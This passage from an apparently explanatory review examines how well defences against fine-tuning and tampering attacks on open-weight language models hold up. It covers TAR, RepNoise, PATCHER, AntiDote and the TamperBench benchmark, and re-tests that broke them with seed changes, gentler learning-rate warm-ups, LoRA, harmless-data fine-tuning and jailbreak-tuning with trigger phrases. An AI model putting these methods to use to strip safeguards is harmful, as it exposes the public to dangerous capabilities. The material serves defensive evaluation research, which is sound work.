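Near-identical attacks show whether a result holds when the set-up changes slightly. A defence that fails when the batch size doubles, for example, is not worth much. But these attacks cannot replace attacks that work differently.

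In *AntiDote*, first released in September 2025, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal used a larger and more varied suite of 52 attacks. It covers three families: prompt jailbreaks, manipulation of the model's internal activations, and direct changes to the weights. Their defence trains a second network that reads the model's activations and uses them to generate harmful LoRA weights. The two networks take turns training, and the model learns to keep refusing with those weights added.

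In the heatmap of results, each row is a defence and each column is an attack. Darker green means less harm, the reverse of TamperBench's shading. AntiDote's row shows low harm for the vast majority of attacks. Sanyal and colleagues highlight two attacks on which Booster and TAR did slightly better. One puts the request in a hypothetical scenario, and the other places it among harmless instructions. They suggest that the harmless material makes the model's internal state look normal, while AntiDote has learned to react to abnormal states. This explanation is plausible, but the heatmap alone is not enough to confirm it.

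Some of the 52 attacks are prompt jailbreaks, including all four that the paper discusses by name. A good score against these does not show that the model resists fine-tuning. The conference paper leaves the list of attacks to an appendix and gives no average for each family, so readers cannot tell from its text how much of AntiDote's advantage comes from prompt attacks.

The abstract of the AntiDote paper describes the defence as up to 27.4% more robust than others, but the conference paper does not explain which scores that number compares. "Up to" also means that the number comes from the most favourable comparison, and readers need the least favourable one to know how badly AntiDote can fail.

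The paper's clearest evidence on fine-tuning comes from a separate experiment with a single type of attack. The team fine-tuned ten models, with 0.6 to 27 billion weights, on data that were 20% harmful. The share of unsafe answers afterwards averaged 7.4% for AntiDote, 9.6% for Booster and 38.6% for plain safety training. Booster did slightly better than AntiDote on one of the ten models. When the harmless part of the data came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Booster and Vaccine did better than AntiDote.

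AntiDote seems to reduce utility only slightly. The loss is less than 0.5% according to the abstract, and the largest loss in the tables is 0.6 percentage points relative to plain safety training. AntiDote scored slightly higher than plain safety training on most tasks. These figures measure accuracy on a task after the model has trained for it, so they are better evidence of whether users can still adapt the model than of what it can do on release.

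### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

If developers train a defence against simulated attacks, the test should include attacks they did not use in training. This is difficult when the same people build the defence and the test, because a sensible developer who finds a successful attack will want to change the defence to stop it.

The two-stage attack in the biosecurity suite defeated early versions of TAR, so the team added a form of it to the attacks rehearsed in training. Accuracy after the two-stage attack then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Accuracy after the other 24 attacks must therefore have fallen by about eight points on average, so the change did more than protect against one attack. But the two-stage attack stayed in the suite, even though TAR is now trained against a form of it.

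Test and training can also overlap by accident. After outside researchers re-tested TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a software library had been overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks had used data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After they fixed the error, TAR still held up consistently for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps the outcome varied with the order of the data. TAR's protection is therefore dependable for about the suite's default attack length.

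*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which rehearses longer attacks at a lower cost. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the model for 1,000 steps to refuse both with and without that change, minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f(w+\delta) + \tfrac{1}{2} f(w),$$

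where $f$ is again the loss on refusals. After that it computes a new $\delta$ and starts over, for 15 rounds in all. TAR simulates a fresh attack for every update, whereas PATCHER uses each one a thousand times.

The main test pairs each of three attack datasets with each of three sets of harmful questions, and repeats each attack with five seeds. The default attack fine-tunes all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, for 2,000 steps. A fifth of the training data is harmful, and the rest consists of mathematics problems. The developers also ran three prompt jailbreaks: GCG; ICA, which puts examples of compliance before the request; and PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The table shows the ASR on AdvBench, one of the three question sets.

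| Defence | Fine-tuning on BeaverTails | Fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning on Toxic-DPO | GCG | ICA | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 12.0% | 95.5% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% | 85.0% | 52.5% | 99.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% | 44.0% | 9.0% | 85.5% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% | 67.5% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| LAT | – | – | – | 47.0% | 6.5% | 55.0% |
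| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 53.5% |

PATCHER has the lowest attack success rate in every column, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the attacker's data. Its training uses a separate portion of BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers. When the attacker also uses BeaverTails, PATCHER beats plain safety training by 37.8 points, compared with only 4.7 points when the attacker uses Toxic-DPO. Averaged over the three question sets, the lead is 30 points for BeaverTails, 21 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 9 for Toxic-DPO. Testing with BeaverTails alone would therefore have made the defence look far stronger.

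PATCHER trains only against changes to the weights, but it does surprisingly well against prompt attacks, matching or beating LAT, a defence that other researchers often use against them. PAIR still succeeds about half the time against both defences.

The size of PATCHER's lead also depends on the judge. The main results use Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model that scores answers from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counted as harmful. When the developers repeated the BeaverTails test with four other judges, PATCHER still had the lowest ASR every time. But its lead over plain safety training, averaged over the three question sets, fell from 30 points to between 3.3 and 5.7, not much more than the variation between seeds. This was mostly because the other judges found far fewer harmful answers from the plainly trained model. The developers take these results as support for their conclusion. The results support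 the ranking but cast doubt on the claim that PATCHER cuts harm by more than half.

One student labelled 650 answers and agreed with 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's "harmful" verdicts, depending on the question set. The paper reports no such check for the other four judges, so the student's labels do not show which judge is right.

The most informative tests of PATCHER are in an appendix, where its developers look for ways to defeat it. These adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows the defence, fall into four groups:

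- **Training settings.** A learning rate five times the default weakened PATCHER, although ten times the default did less damage than five. The choice of optimiser mattered even more. With RMSProp the overall ASR was 44.9%, compared with about 21% for the default attack, while a newer optimiser called Muon reached only 4.0%.
- **Training objective.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here teaches the model to prefer a harmful answer to its own refusal, pushed the ASR above 40%. Training the model only to avoid its own refusals was generally less effective. In one setting, though, 200 steps of this followed by ordinary harmful fine-tuning did more damage to PATCHER than to the plainly trained model.
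- **Order of the data.** Harmful examples did more damage when they came after the harmless ones than when they came first. PATCHER beat the other defences either way.
- **LoRA.** At the default learning rate, PATCHER was about as harmful as Booster and plain safety training. At five times that rate its ASR passed 60%, which was still the lowest of any defence in the test.

The LoRA result shows that a defence can do well in its main comparison and still have a simple weakness. PATCHER's main comparison uses only full-parameter fine-tuning, which is harder to resist in general but is also the kind of attack PATCHER is trained against. LoRA also worked less well for honest users, who reached 17% to 20% accuracy on the mathematics task when they fine-tuned PATCHER with it, compared with 30% when they trained all the weights.

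The PATCHER paper proposes adding more learning rates, optimisers and training objectives to the rehearsals. That would probably help, as it did for TAR, but the next test would need new attacks.

### How rival defences fare

A new defence nearly always outperforms older ones in the paper that introduces it. This is partly because researchers build on earlier work and seldom publish a method that does worse. But the comparison may also be unfair to the older defences, because most defences need careful tuning and developers know their own method far better than anyone else's.

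The same defences can look very different from one paper to the next. In this table, each row shows how much harm remained after fine-tuning in one paper's tests:

| Tests by | Plain safety training | TAR | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues (refusal, five attacks) | 72.5% | 63.9% | – | – |
| Sanyal and colleagues (ten models, averaged) | 38.6% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 9.6% |
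| The PATCHER paper (BeaverTails attack, AdvBench) | 56.0% | 91.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |

The papers use different models, data and judges, so numbers in different rows are not comparable. A defence that helps in one paper should still help in another, but this does not always happen. In the AntiDote paper, Booster removes three quarters of the harm that remains with plain safety training, but in the PATCHER paper it removes none. TAR gives a modest improvement in the first two rows and by far the worst result in the third.

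Some of this may reflect real differences between the attacks. The PATCHER paper argues that most earlier defences, including Booster and Vaccine, target LoRA-type training and fall short when an attacker changes every weight. The AntiDote conference paper does not specify which kind of fine-tuning it used for its figures, so it is hard to tell whether this difference explains the gap.

Tuning is the other likely cause. PATCHER's developers tried 8 settings for Vaccine and 16 for Booster and kept the best one for each. They describe no such search for TAR. They followed its official code, with some changes such as much smaller training batches, and used a weight of 4.0 for the tamper-resistance term. Tamirisa and colleagues used 4.0 for biosecurity but 0.1 for refusal. The official code may differ from the published settings, but a weight 40 times too large could easily damage a model's safety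 training.

One result supports this suspicion. When PATCHER's developers moved to Llama-3-8B, they ran out of memory while training TAR, so they tested the model that TAR's own team had released. Its ASR on AdvBench was 80.8% after the attack, compared with 90.7% for plain safety training, so TAR now helped a little. It also helped on a second question set but was still worse than plain training on the third. The comparison is imperfect because TAR's team started from Meta's chat model, which already had safety training, while PATCHER's developers trained their versions from a model without any.

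Tamirisa and colleagues had similar difficulties when they compared TAR with rival defences. They searched 16 combinations of settings for most of the unlearning methods in their comparison. They also adapted SOPHON, a defence designed for image models, to language models. Despite heavy tuning, the resulting model scored 27% on general knowledge before any attack, barely above chance. They reported that it was unusable, so its low WMDP scores don't show how well SOPHON's approach could work. In the refusal tests, two of the rival defences used different base models from TAR, so those scores reflect both the defence and the model.

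When a rival defence does worse than plain safety training, it may really be harmful, or it may have had the wrong settings. Authors could help readers tell which by reproducing the rival's published result before changing the model or the attack. A shared benchmark reduces the problem of wrong settings for attacks, since Hossain and colleagues tune each attack separately for every model, but someone still has to tune the defences.

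### Narrow suites

A narrow test can be useful if the paper's claims are equally narrow. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Vaccine and Booster into a single method, VaccineBooster, and asked whether the two complement each other. They considered a customer of a fine-tuning service who mixes harmful examples into harmless data, and they tested only Llama-2-7B.

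The tests measured the content of the answers separately from the rate of refusal, and each measure favoured a different defence. VaccineBooster had the lowest score on OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.315, meaning its answers contained the least flagged material. A version with only the Booster component refused most often, at 50%.

The test had only ten prompts and one run per configuration, with no fixed seed. A refusal rate of 50% means five refusals. If the prompts are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 19% to 81%, and this does not account for differences between training runs. Akram and colleagues say they report a pattern and have not established a statistical effect.

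Other suites are narrow because of the attacker they assume. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, add a gate after the model's last main layer. The gate does not check requests or block answers when someone uses the model. It acts during training, when it stops harmful examples from changing the layers before it. If $h$ is the activation that enters the gate, written as a row of numbers, the gate computes

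$$O(h) = (h W h^{\mathsf T})\,h,$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix. Every term of the gradient with respect to $h$ contains $hW$ or $hW^{\mathsf T}$. The developers choose $W$ so that both are close to zero for harmful examples, which leaves almost no gradient to pass back. A second added component then reverses the distortion, so that the model's output stays nearly the same as before.

Across six combinations of model and dataset, the attack success rate after fine-tuning stayed close to its level before release. The attacker had one graphics card and roughly 100 harmful examples. The defender calibrated the gate on harmful data from the same distribution as the attacker's, so these tests do not show how well the gate works against an attacker with very different data.

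Huang, Zeng and colleagues restrict the threat model further by excluding any attacker who deletes, bypasses, replaces or separately retrains the gate. They assume that the provider protects it, for instance by encrypting it or entangling it with the rest of the model, and argue that getting around such protection would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They say they have not validated a finished product of this kind. The results are therefore relevant to a provider who can keep part of the model out of the user's reach. With an ordinary open-weight release, anyone can edit the model's architecture as well as its weights. Because the added components hardly change the output, an attacker could remove them and fine-tune what is left.

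## Independent re-tests of published defences

Once developers release a defended model's weights, other researchers can attack it with methods the developers did not choose. One successful attack refutes a claim of resistance, but failed attacks are only weak evidence for it. If an attack fails in five independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and a different attack might work every time. Outsiders can test only released models or their own attempts to reproduce unreleased ones.

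The most detailed re-test covers two defences, TAR and RepNoise. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, chose them because the teams that developed them had stated which attacks their defence should withstand and where it failed. They used only fine-tuning attacks, since neither team had claimed to stop other kinds of attack, and checked their set-up with both teams. Then they made small changes to the original tests.

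In the table, TAR's results are accuracies on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25% and the undefended model scores 71%. RepNoise's results are for harmful questions put to a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Change to the test | Defence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data order, five seeds | TAR | No recovery in two attacks, about 45% in a third | Over 60% in the best run of each attack |
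| Random data order, five seeds | RepNoise | Over 90% of questions refused | In the worst run, about as harmful as the undefended model at two of three learning rates |
| Standard training code | RepNoise | Harm varied between runs | As harmful as the undefended model |
| Gentler learning-rate schedule | TAR | Erratic, with some failed attacks | Large recovery every time |
| Chat format, with written answers | TAR, first version | 24% | Over 45% |
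| Harmless training data only | Both | Little harm or hazardous knowledge | Large recovery |

### Random data order

Fine-tuning normally shuffles its training examples using a random seed. RepNoise's developers had turned shuffling off and had the model always pick the most likely next token, so their attack gave the same result every time. TAR's code shuffled the examples, but a software library overrode the seeds. Qi and colleagues restored the randomness and ran each attack five times.

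The published scores for both defences fell within the range of the five runs, so the developers had reported genuine results. However, a single run is weak evidence when scores vary this much.

An attacker whose run fails can try again with another seed. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ runs on average, so a defence that stops four out of five runs forces the attacker to make five on average. This gives some protection, but not much if each run takes little compute.

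In an MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) found the same weakness in TAR. Zhang attacked it with full-parameter fine-tuning and with less resource-intensive methods that train few weights. TAR resisted better than models without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some random starts and failed from others. Zhang calls this a critical security risk because a single successful run gives the attacker a model to misuse.

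### Training code and settings

An attack's strength also depends on the training code used to run it. Qi and colleagues replaced the RepNoise team's code with a widely used program from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the attack then succeeded more consistently.

A flaw in the original training code may explain part of the difference. The code trained the model to predict the questions and the padding (filler that brings texts to the same length) as well as the harmful answers, which probably weakened the attack. The new set-up also sampled the model's answers at random, so the training code may not account for the whole difference.

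Another problem with the RepNoise test was that 75.3% of the test items also appeared in the data used to train both the defence and the attack. This overlap could have helped either one. Qi and colleagues therefore built new attack and test sets that shared no items with each other or with the defence's training data. On these sets, RepNoise still did no better than the undefended model.

The re-test of TAR changed the learning-rate schedule of one of the original attacks. That attack raised the learning rate gradually over its first steps and then held it constant. The new version took longer to raise the rate and then lowered it again. It needed no more computing power than the original, but reliably recovered most of the hazardous knowledge.

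The researchers who re-tested TAR designed this attack after studying how the defence works. When they fine-tuned the TAR model with the original settings, the gradients in the first few steps were enormous. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke before it could relearn anything. A gentler start keeps the first changes small, and the attacker's loss then falls smoothly. The same instability may explain why the order of the data matters so much, since the first few batches could determine whether the model breaks.

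Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid a defence that works by disrupting the start of the attack. In early experiments, one training objective produced models on which the attacker's loss rose sharply for a few steps and then fell. They switched to another objective, which kept the attack from succeeding at any of the 64 simulated steps. The re-test suggests that the released model still relied partly on disrupting the start.

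Qi and colleagues also confirmed that LoRA largely breaks TAR, as TAR's developers had reported. They objected that the average over all the attacks hid this weakness.

### Prompt format

The first released version of TAR gave up some of its hidden knowledge without any fine-tuning. WMDP's standard test asks plain questions and scores only the likeliest letter. Qi and colleagues tried adding the special marker that normally opens a text, the formatting that Llama 3 uses for chats, or both:

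| Model | Plain question | With opening marker | With chat format | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.1% | 73.2% | 56.5% | 50.2% |
| TAR, first version | 24.0% | 39.8% | 30.0% | 35.4% |
| TAR, second version | 28.1% | 24.3% | 25.1% | 25.1% |

Adding one marker raised the first TAR version's score by almost 16 points. The chat format lowered the undefended model's score, probably because a model in a chat tends to write a sentence instead of starting with an answer letter. Qi and colleagues therefore let the first TAR version write full answers and had GPT-4o or people identify the option it had chosen. Its accuracy then exceeded 45%. With both scores corrected for guessing, it got at least 27%, compared with 61% for the undefended model on plain questions.

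On 14 October 2024, TAR's developers, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, announced in their public code repository, *tamper-resistance* (2024), that they had found contamination in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. According to Qi and colleagues, the data contained many biology-related examples, so the model had been trained to keep some of the knowledge TAR was meant to remove. The developers released a second version and asked people to use it for evaluations. Qi and colleagues used it in their main tests and found that changing the prompt format no longer revealed the knowledge.

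But when Qi and colleagues asked the second version 100 basic, harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is, it often replied with gibberish. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to another language model, in this case GPT-2. The average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first version and 16.4 for the second.

Both versions did badly on many other tasks too:

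| Test | No defence | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

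These figures favour TAR, because Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without the opening marker and kept the better result. Scores on MMLU, the measure of general ability in TAR's main results, fall by about ten points. MMLU misses most of the damage because the tester only compares the probabilities of four letters, and a model can favour the right letter even if it cannot write a coherent paragraph. The other tests require written answers.

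The last two rows show that TAR made the model *more* willing to answer harmful requests in general. Qi and colleagues suggest that training the model to forget hazardous knowledge may have weakened its earlier refusal training.

### Harmless training data

The RepNoise paper describes its method as removing harmful information, and the TAR paper describes its method as unlearning. Qi and colleagues propose testing such claims by training the model on data that does not contain the supposedly removed knowledge. If the knowledge is really gone, this training should not bring it back.

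The RepNoise defence failed a re-test that used just 100 harmless fine-tuning examples. In one experiment, the examples taught the model to take on an obedient persona. In another, they were ordinary questions and answers that earlier researchers had identified as especially likely to weaken safety training. Both times, the model largely went back to answering harmful questions, and the attack used less computing power than the longer of the original attacks with harmful examples.

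TAR failed when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected by it on text that the developers had wanted the model to remember, and the model's accuracy on the hazardous biology questions largely recovered. With some settings and seeds, its accuracy on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions also recovered, even when the training text was about biology. Biology text is unlikely to have taught the model cybersecurity, so TAR had probably not removed that knowledge.

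The result of this check depends on the harmless data and settings used. When TAR's own developers fine-tuned it on economics text, its score on the hazardous questions rose by only two points. A defence can pass with one dataset and fail with another, so a pass is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### What a claim should state

Qi and colleagues compare a good safety claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. They want developers of defences to be equally specific about which changes to the model they considered and how hard they tried to break the defence. A defence that only stops harmless fine-tuning from accidentally eroding refusals would still be useful, provided its developers claimed no more than that.

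Their checklist for developers has five parts:

- Repeat each attack with several random seeds and report the worst result.
- Use attack code that many people have already tested.
- Search thoroughly through the attacks that the claim covers, or narrow the claim.
- Test a wide range of abilities and safety behaviours, to catch side effects.
- Before claiming that a model has unlearned something, try other prompt formats and fine-tune it on unrelated data.

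They also call for adaptive attacks, like their own use of a gentler learning-rate schedule against TAR.

The 2025 published version of the TAR paper follows some of this advice. According to Qi and colleagues, the 2024 version claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The published version claims resistance to attacks of only hundreds of steps, averages the results over several seeds, and states that the defence is meant only for fine-tuning attacks. The attacks by Qi and colleagues ran for 1,000 steps, so their success does not in itself contradict the narrower claim.

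### Eleven attacks on 74 models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader re-test but examined each defence less closely. They attacked 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology and nine other versions, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests.

Five of the attacks work through prompts: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST and an adapted form of PAIR, which all search for text to add to the question, and a prompt that the team wrote by hand. The other six attacks tamper with the model:

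- One is an embedding attack.
- One alters the activations in an inner layer.
- Pruning deletes the least important weights.
- Three fine-tune the model: LoRA on harmless general text, and LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning on biology papers.

Each attack on an unlearned model had to work for all the test questions at once. This prevented an attack from forcing the model to pick the right letter for one question, so a higher score was a sign that the model still had the knowledge.

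To compare the unlearning methods before any attack, Che and colleagues calculated a score that rewards lost hazardous knowledge and penalises lost utility. If $W$ is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and $U$ is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, then

$$S = \frac{(W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{unlearned}}) - (U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{unlearned}})}{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{guessing}}}.$$

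A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on the hazardous questions and loses nothing else. TAR's accuracy on those questions fell from 70% to 28%, but $U$ also fell, from 0.65 to 0.27, so its score is only $(0.42-0.38)/0.45 \approx 0.09$.

The table shows the best version of each method, with accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Method | How it treats hazardous text | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
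|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Makes the text unlikely | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | Disturbs the activations | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | Does the same under simulated attack | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Turns the activations into noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | Imitates a model ignorant of the subject | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RR | Diverts the activations | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
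| TAR | Rehearses fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Removes selected parts of the activations | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Testing RR with prompts alone would have greatly understated its vulnerability. The best prompt attack raised its accuracy by 2 points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. TAR was the only method that resisted tampering well, but Che and colleagues call this unremarkable because the model's writing was often not fluent.

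These results are better evidence about the methods than about their developers' best models. Che and colleagues trained 64 of the 65 unlearned models themselves, saving eight versions of each method as training progressed. The other, the second version of TAR, came from TAR's developers. Che and colleagues trained their own TAR models against 16 simulated steps of fine-tuning at a time, compared with 64 in the original, so these models may have been weaker. This doubt applies less to RepNoise, because Domenic Rosati, the lead author of the RepNoise paper, is one of Che's co-authors.

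The refusal tests used nine existing models, including released versions of RR, LAT and TAR, as well as one model trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning weakened all the safety-trained models.

### How much one attack reveals about others

Che and colleagues also asked whether a tester needs all 11 attacks. They tabulated how much each attack raised each unlearned model's WMDP accuracy, giving more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying patterns that could reproduce most of the table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, and 96% in the refusal tests.

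Attacks therefore seem to exploit a small number of weaknesses, although the percentages probably overstate this. The 65 models come from only eight methods, and versions saved during one training run are likely to resemble each other. The refusal tests used only nine models, so the analysis could find at most eight patterns there.

Prompt attacks gave the most similar results, with pairwise correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 across the models. By the formula for near-duplicate attacks, five attacks with a correlation of 0.78 give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Tampering attacks varied more, and even LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning gave noticeably different results. A tester with a limited budget would learn more by adding a fine-tuning attack than by adding another prompt attack.

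Tampering can also help estimate how well a model will resist prompt attacks that nobody has tried yet. This is useful for closed models too, whose users can only send prompts. On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning was at least as effective as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning was at least as effective on 60 of the 65 models. In the refusal tests, fine-tuning was at least as effective as the prompt attacks on every model except the one trained to comply.

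Fine-tuning therefore gives a useful upper estimate of what prompts can do, but the exceptions show that prompts can sometimes do more. In the refusal tests, fine-tuning did not generally outdo Cascade, a private attack that spreads its requests over several turns of a conversation.

Pruning and harmless fine-tuning best predicted which models were most vulnerable to prompts, though the attacks that predict this are not necessarily the most damaging. Their results still correlated with those of the institute's private attack, while the correlations for other tampering attacks weakened. Adding tampering attacks to prompt attacks made forecasts of the worst prompt attack somewhat more accurate, but did not improve forecasts of the average one. The forecasts also carried over poorly to a different test of hazardous biology, so they are more reliable for new attacks than for new subjects.

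### Claimed and re-tested resistance

Unlearning was especially easy to undo. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning reversed the best methods, and that models regained more than 30 points of accuracy under every method that had kept them useful. Their appendix lists four fine-tuning attacks of 25 or 50 steps among the nine they used, so some of the recovery may have taken more than 16 steps.

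In their most striking result, a single update of all the weights, calculated from 64 examples, raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. According to the appendix, the examples came from biology papers without hazardous content. The attack must therefore mostly have uncovered knowledge that the model already had, as in the experiments by Qi and colleagues.

Casper and colleagues see a wide gap between what developers claim and what outsiders find. Defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In other researchers' tests, the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and they usually made the model much less knowledgeable and fluent. The review's co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, who helped to develop TAR, Frank Rudzicz, who helped to develop RepNoise, and researchers from each of the two large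 re-tests, so people on both sides of the dispute have endorsed the figure of several hundred steps.

Part of the gap comes from the units, because one step usually processes many examples. An attack of 500 steps with 32 examples each processes 16,000 examples, counting repeats, so a defence that survives it could truthfully be described as withstanding either 500 steps or 16,000 examples. TAR allows a fairer comparison because its developers counted steps throughout. Their claim fell from 5,000 steps to hundreds between the two versions of the paper, which agrees with the review's estimate.

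The estimate applies to defences that developers add after pretraining. Models with filtered pretraining data, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, have resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. The outside tests behind the estimate date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover newer defences such as PATCHER.

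## A shared benchmark with tuned attacks

Teams that re-test published defences choose their own attacks and judges, so their results are hard to compare. A shared benchmark runs the same attacks on every model and scores them all the same way. Hossain and colleagues describe TamperBench as the first benchmark to do this for tampering with open-weight models. They released it in February 2026 and presented a heavily revised version in August at KDD, a data-mining conference. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from the KDD version.

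### The forerunner

TamperBench grew out of a smaller toolkit, *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), which put datasets, defences and measures of harm behind a common interface. The *SafeTuneBed* paper looked at 24 defences from the previous year and found that the developers of over 60% of them had used a unique combination of datasets. Hossain and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on seven ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up 0%, 5% or 30% of the data.

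With no defence, the attack success rate rose from 13% on clean data to over 62% at the highest harmful share. Vaccine slowed the rise when there was little harmful data, but at 30% harmful data the model it protected was about as harmful as the undefended one. Lisa, which mixes safety training into the customer's own training run, did best at 30%. But on clean data Lisa was the least safe, with success rates of up to 39%, compared with 12% to 25% for Vaccine and the undefended model. Which defence looks best therefore depends on how much harmful data the tester assumes.

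SafeTuneBed had two weaknesses as a test of defences. It used one fixed set of training settings for each fine-tuning task rather than searching for the settings that would do the most damage. It also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which greatly overestimates harm. TamperBench instead tunes its attacks and uses the StrongREJECT score.

### Models and attacks

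The main TamperBench heatmap covers 21 models. Sixteen are ordinary releases from three families: Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights; Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion; and Mistral with 7 billion. Each size appears both as a base model, which has only been pretrained, and as a post-trained model, which has also been taught to follow instructions and usually to refuse harmful ones.

The other five are defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct: TAR, RR, LAT, CRL and ReFAT. ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) simulates the removal of the model's refusal direction during safety training. For all five, Hossain and colleagues used the weights published by the defence's developers, which rules out a faulty reimplementation as the cause of a poor result.

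They ran nine attacks on each model:

| Group | Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Full-parameter fine-tuning | Trains all the weights on text from books |
| Benign | LoRA fine-tuning | Trains a small set of added weights on the same text |
| Malicious | Full-parameter fine-tuning | Trains all the weights on harmful requests with compliant answers |
| Malicious | LoRA fine-tuning | Trains added weights on the same harmful examples |
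| Malicious | Multilingual fine-tuning | Trains all the weights on a French translation of them |
| Malicious | Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Uses LoRA and adds an irrelevant trigger phrase to the examples |
| Malicious | Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | Uses LoRA and adds an innocent-looking remark about style or context |
| Malicious | Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Uses LoRA and adds a framing that stresses helpfulness over safety |
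| Malicious | Embedding attack | Leaves the weights alone and searches for harmful numerical inputs |

All the fine-tuning attacks use 1,350 examples, and the malicious ones take theirs from the same collection, which makes some rows easy to compare. For instance, jailbreak-tuning is the plain LoRA attack plus a framing, so the difference between those rows is roughly the effect of the framing.

### What the search covers

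For eight of the nine attacks, the testers ran 40 trials per attack on each model. They used Optuna, a program that chooses the settings for each trial based on earlier results. It varied the learning rate and its schedule, the number of training steps (up to about a thousand), the chat format and, for LoRA, the number of added weights. This produced 6,720 attacked copies across 21 models. The testers kept the most harmful copy that stayed within the 10% utility bound.

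The benchmark ran the embedding attack with only one setting, because searching for a better one would have taken too much compute. A pale cell in its row could therefore mean that the attack is weak or that the setting didn't suit the model. In the February version, the attack raised harm comparatively little in models with seven or eight billion weights, but this is weak evidence that those models resist it.

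Tuning also changes the meaning of the benign rows. They are supposed to represent a developer who adapts a model in good faith and would choose settings that work well for their task, but the search picks the settings that damage safety most. These cells are best read as the worst accident the search found, and a typical accident is probably milder.

The search is also limited to one optimiser, AdamW. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues searched over three optimisers for a LoRA attack, and the best trials still used AdamW. But that model had no added defence, and PATCHER reports that the choice of optimiser mattered a great deal against its own defence, so the result may not carry over to defended models.

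The searched settings also leave out a gradual warm-up of the learning rate. Qi and colleagues relied on a longer warm-up in the attack that reliably broke TAR, one of the defences TamperBench tests. TamperBench may therefore have missed the best-known attack on TAR, and its scores for that defence could be too favourable.

### The heatmap by row

Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning has the highest score in 14 of the 21 models. These are the average scores over all the models:

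| Malicious attack | Average harm |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | 0.76 |

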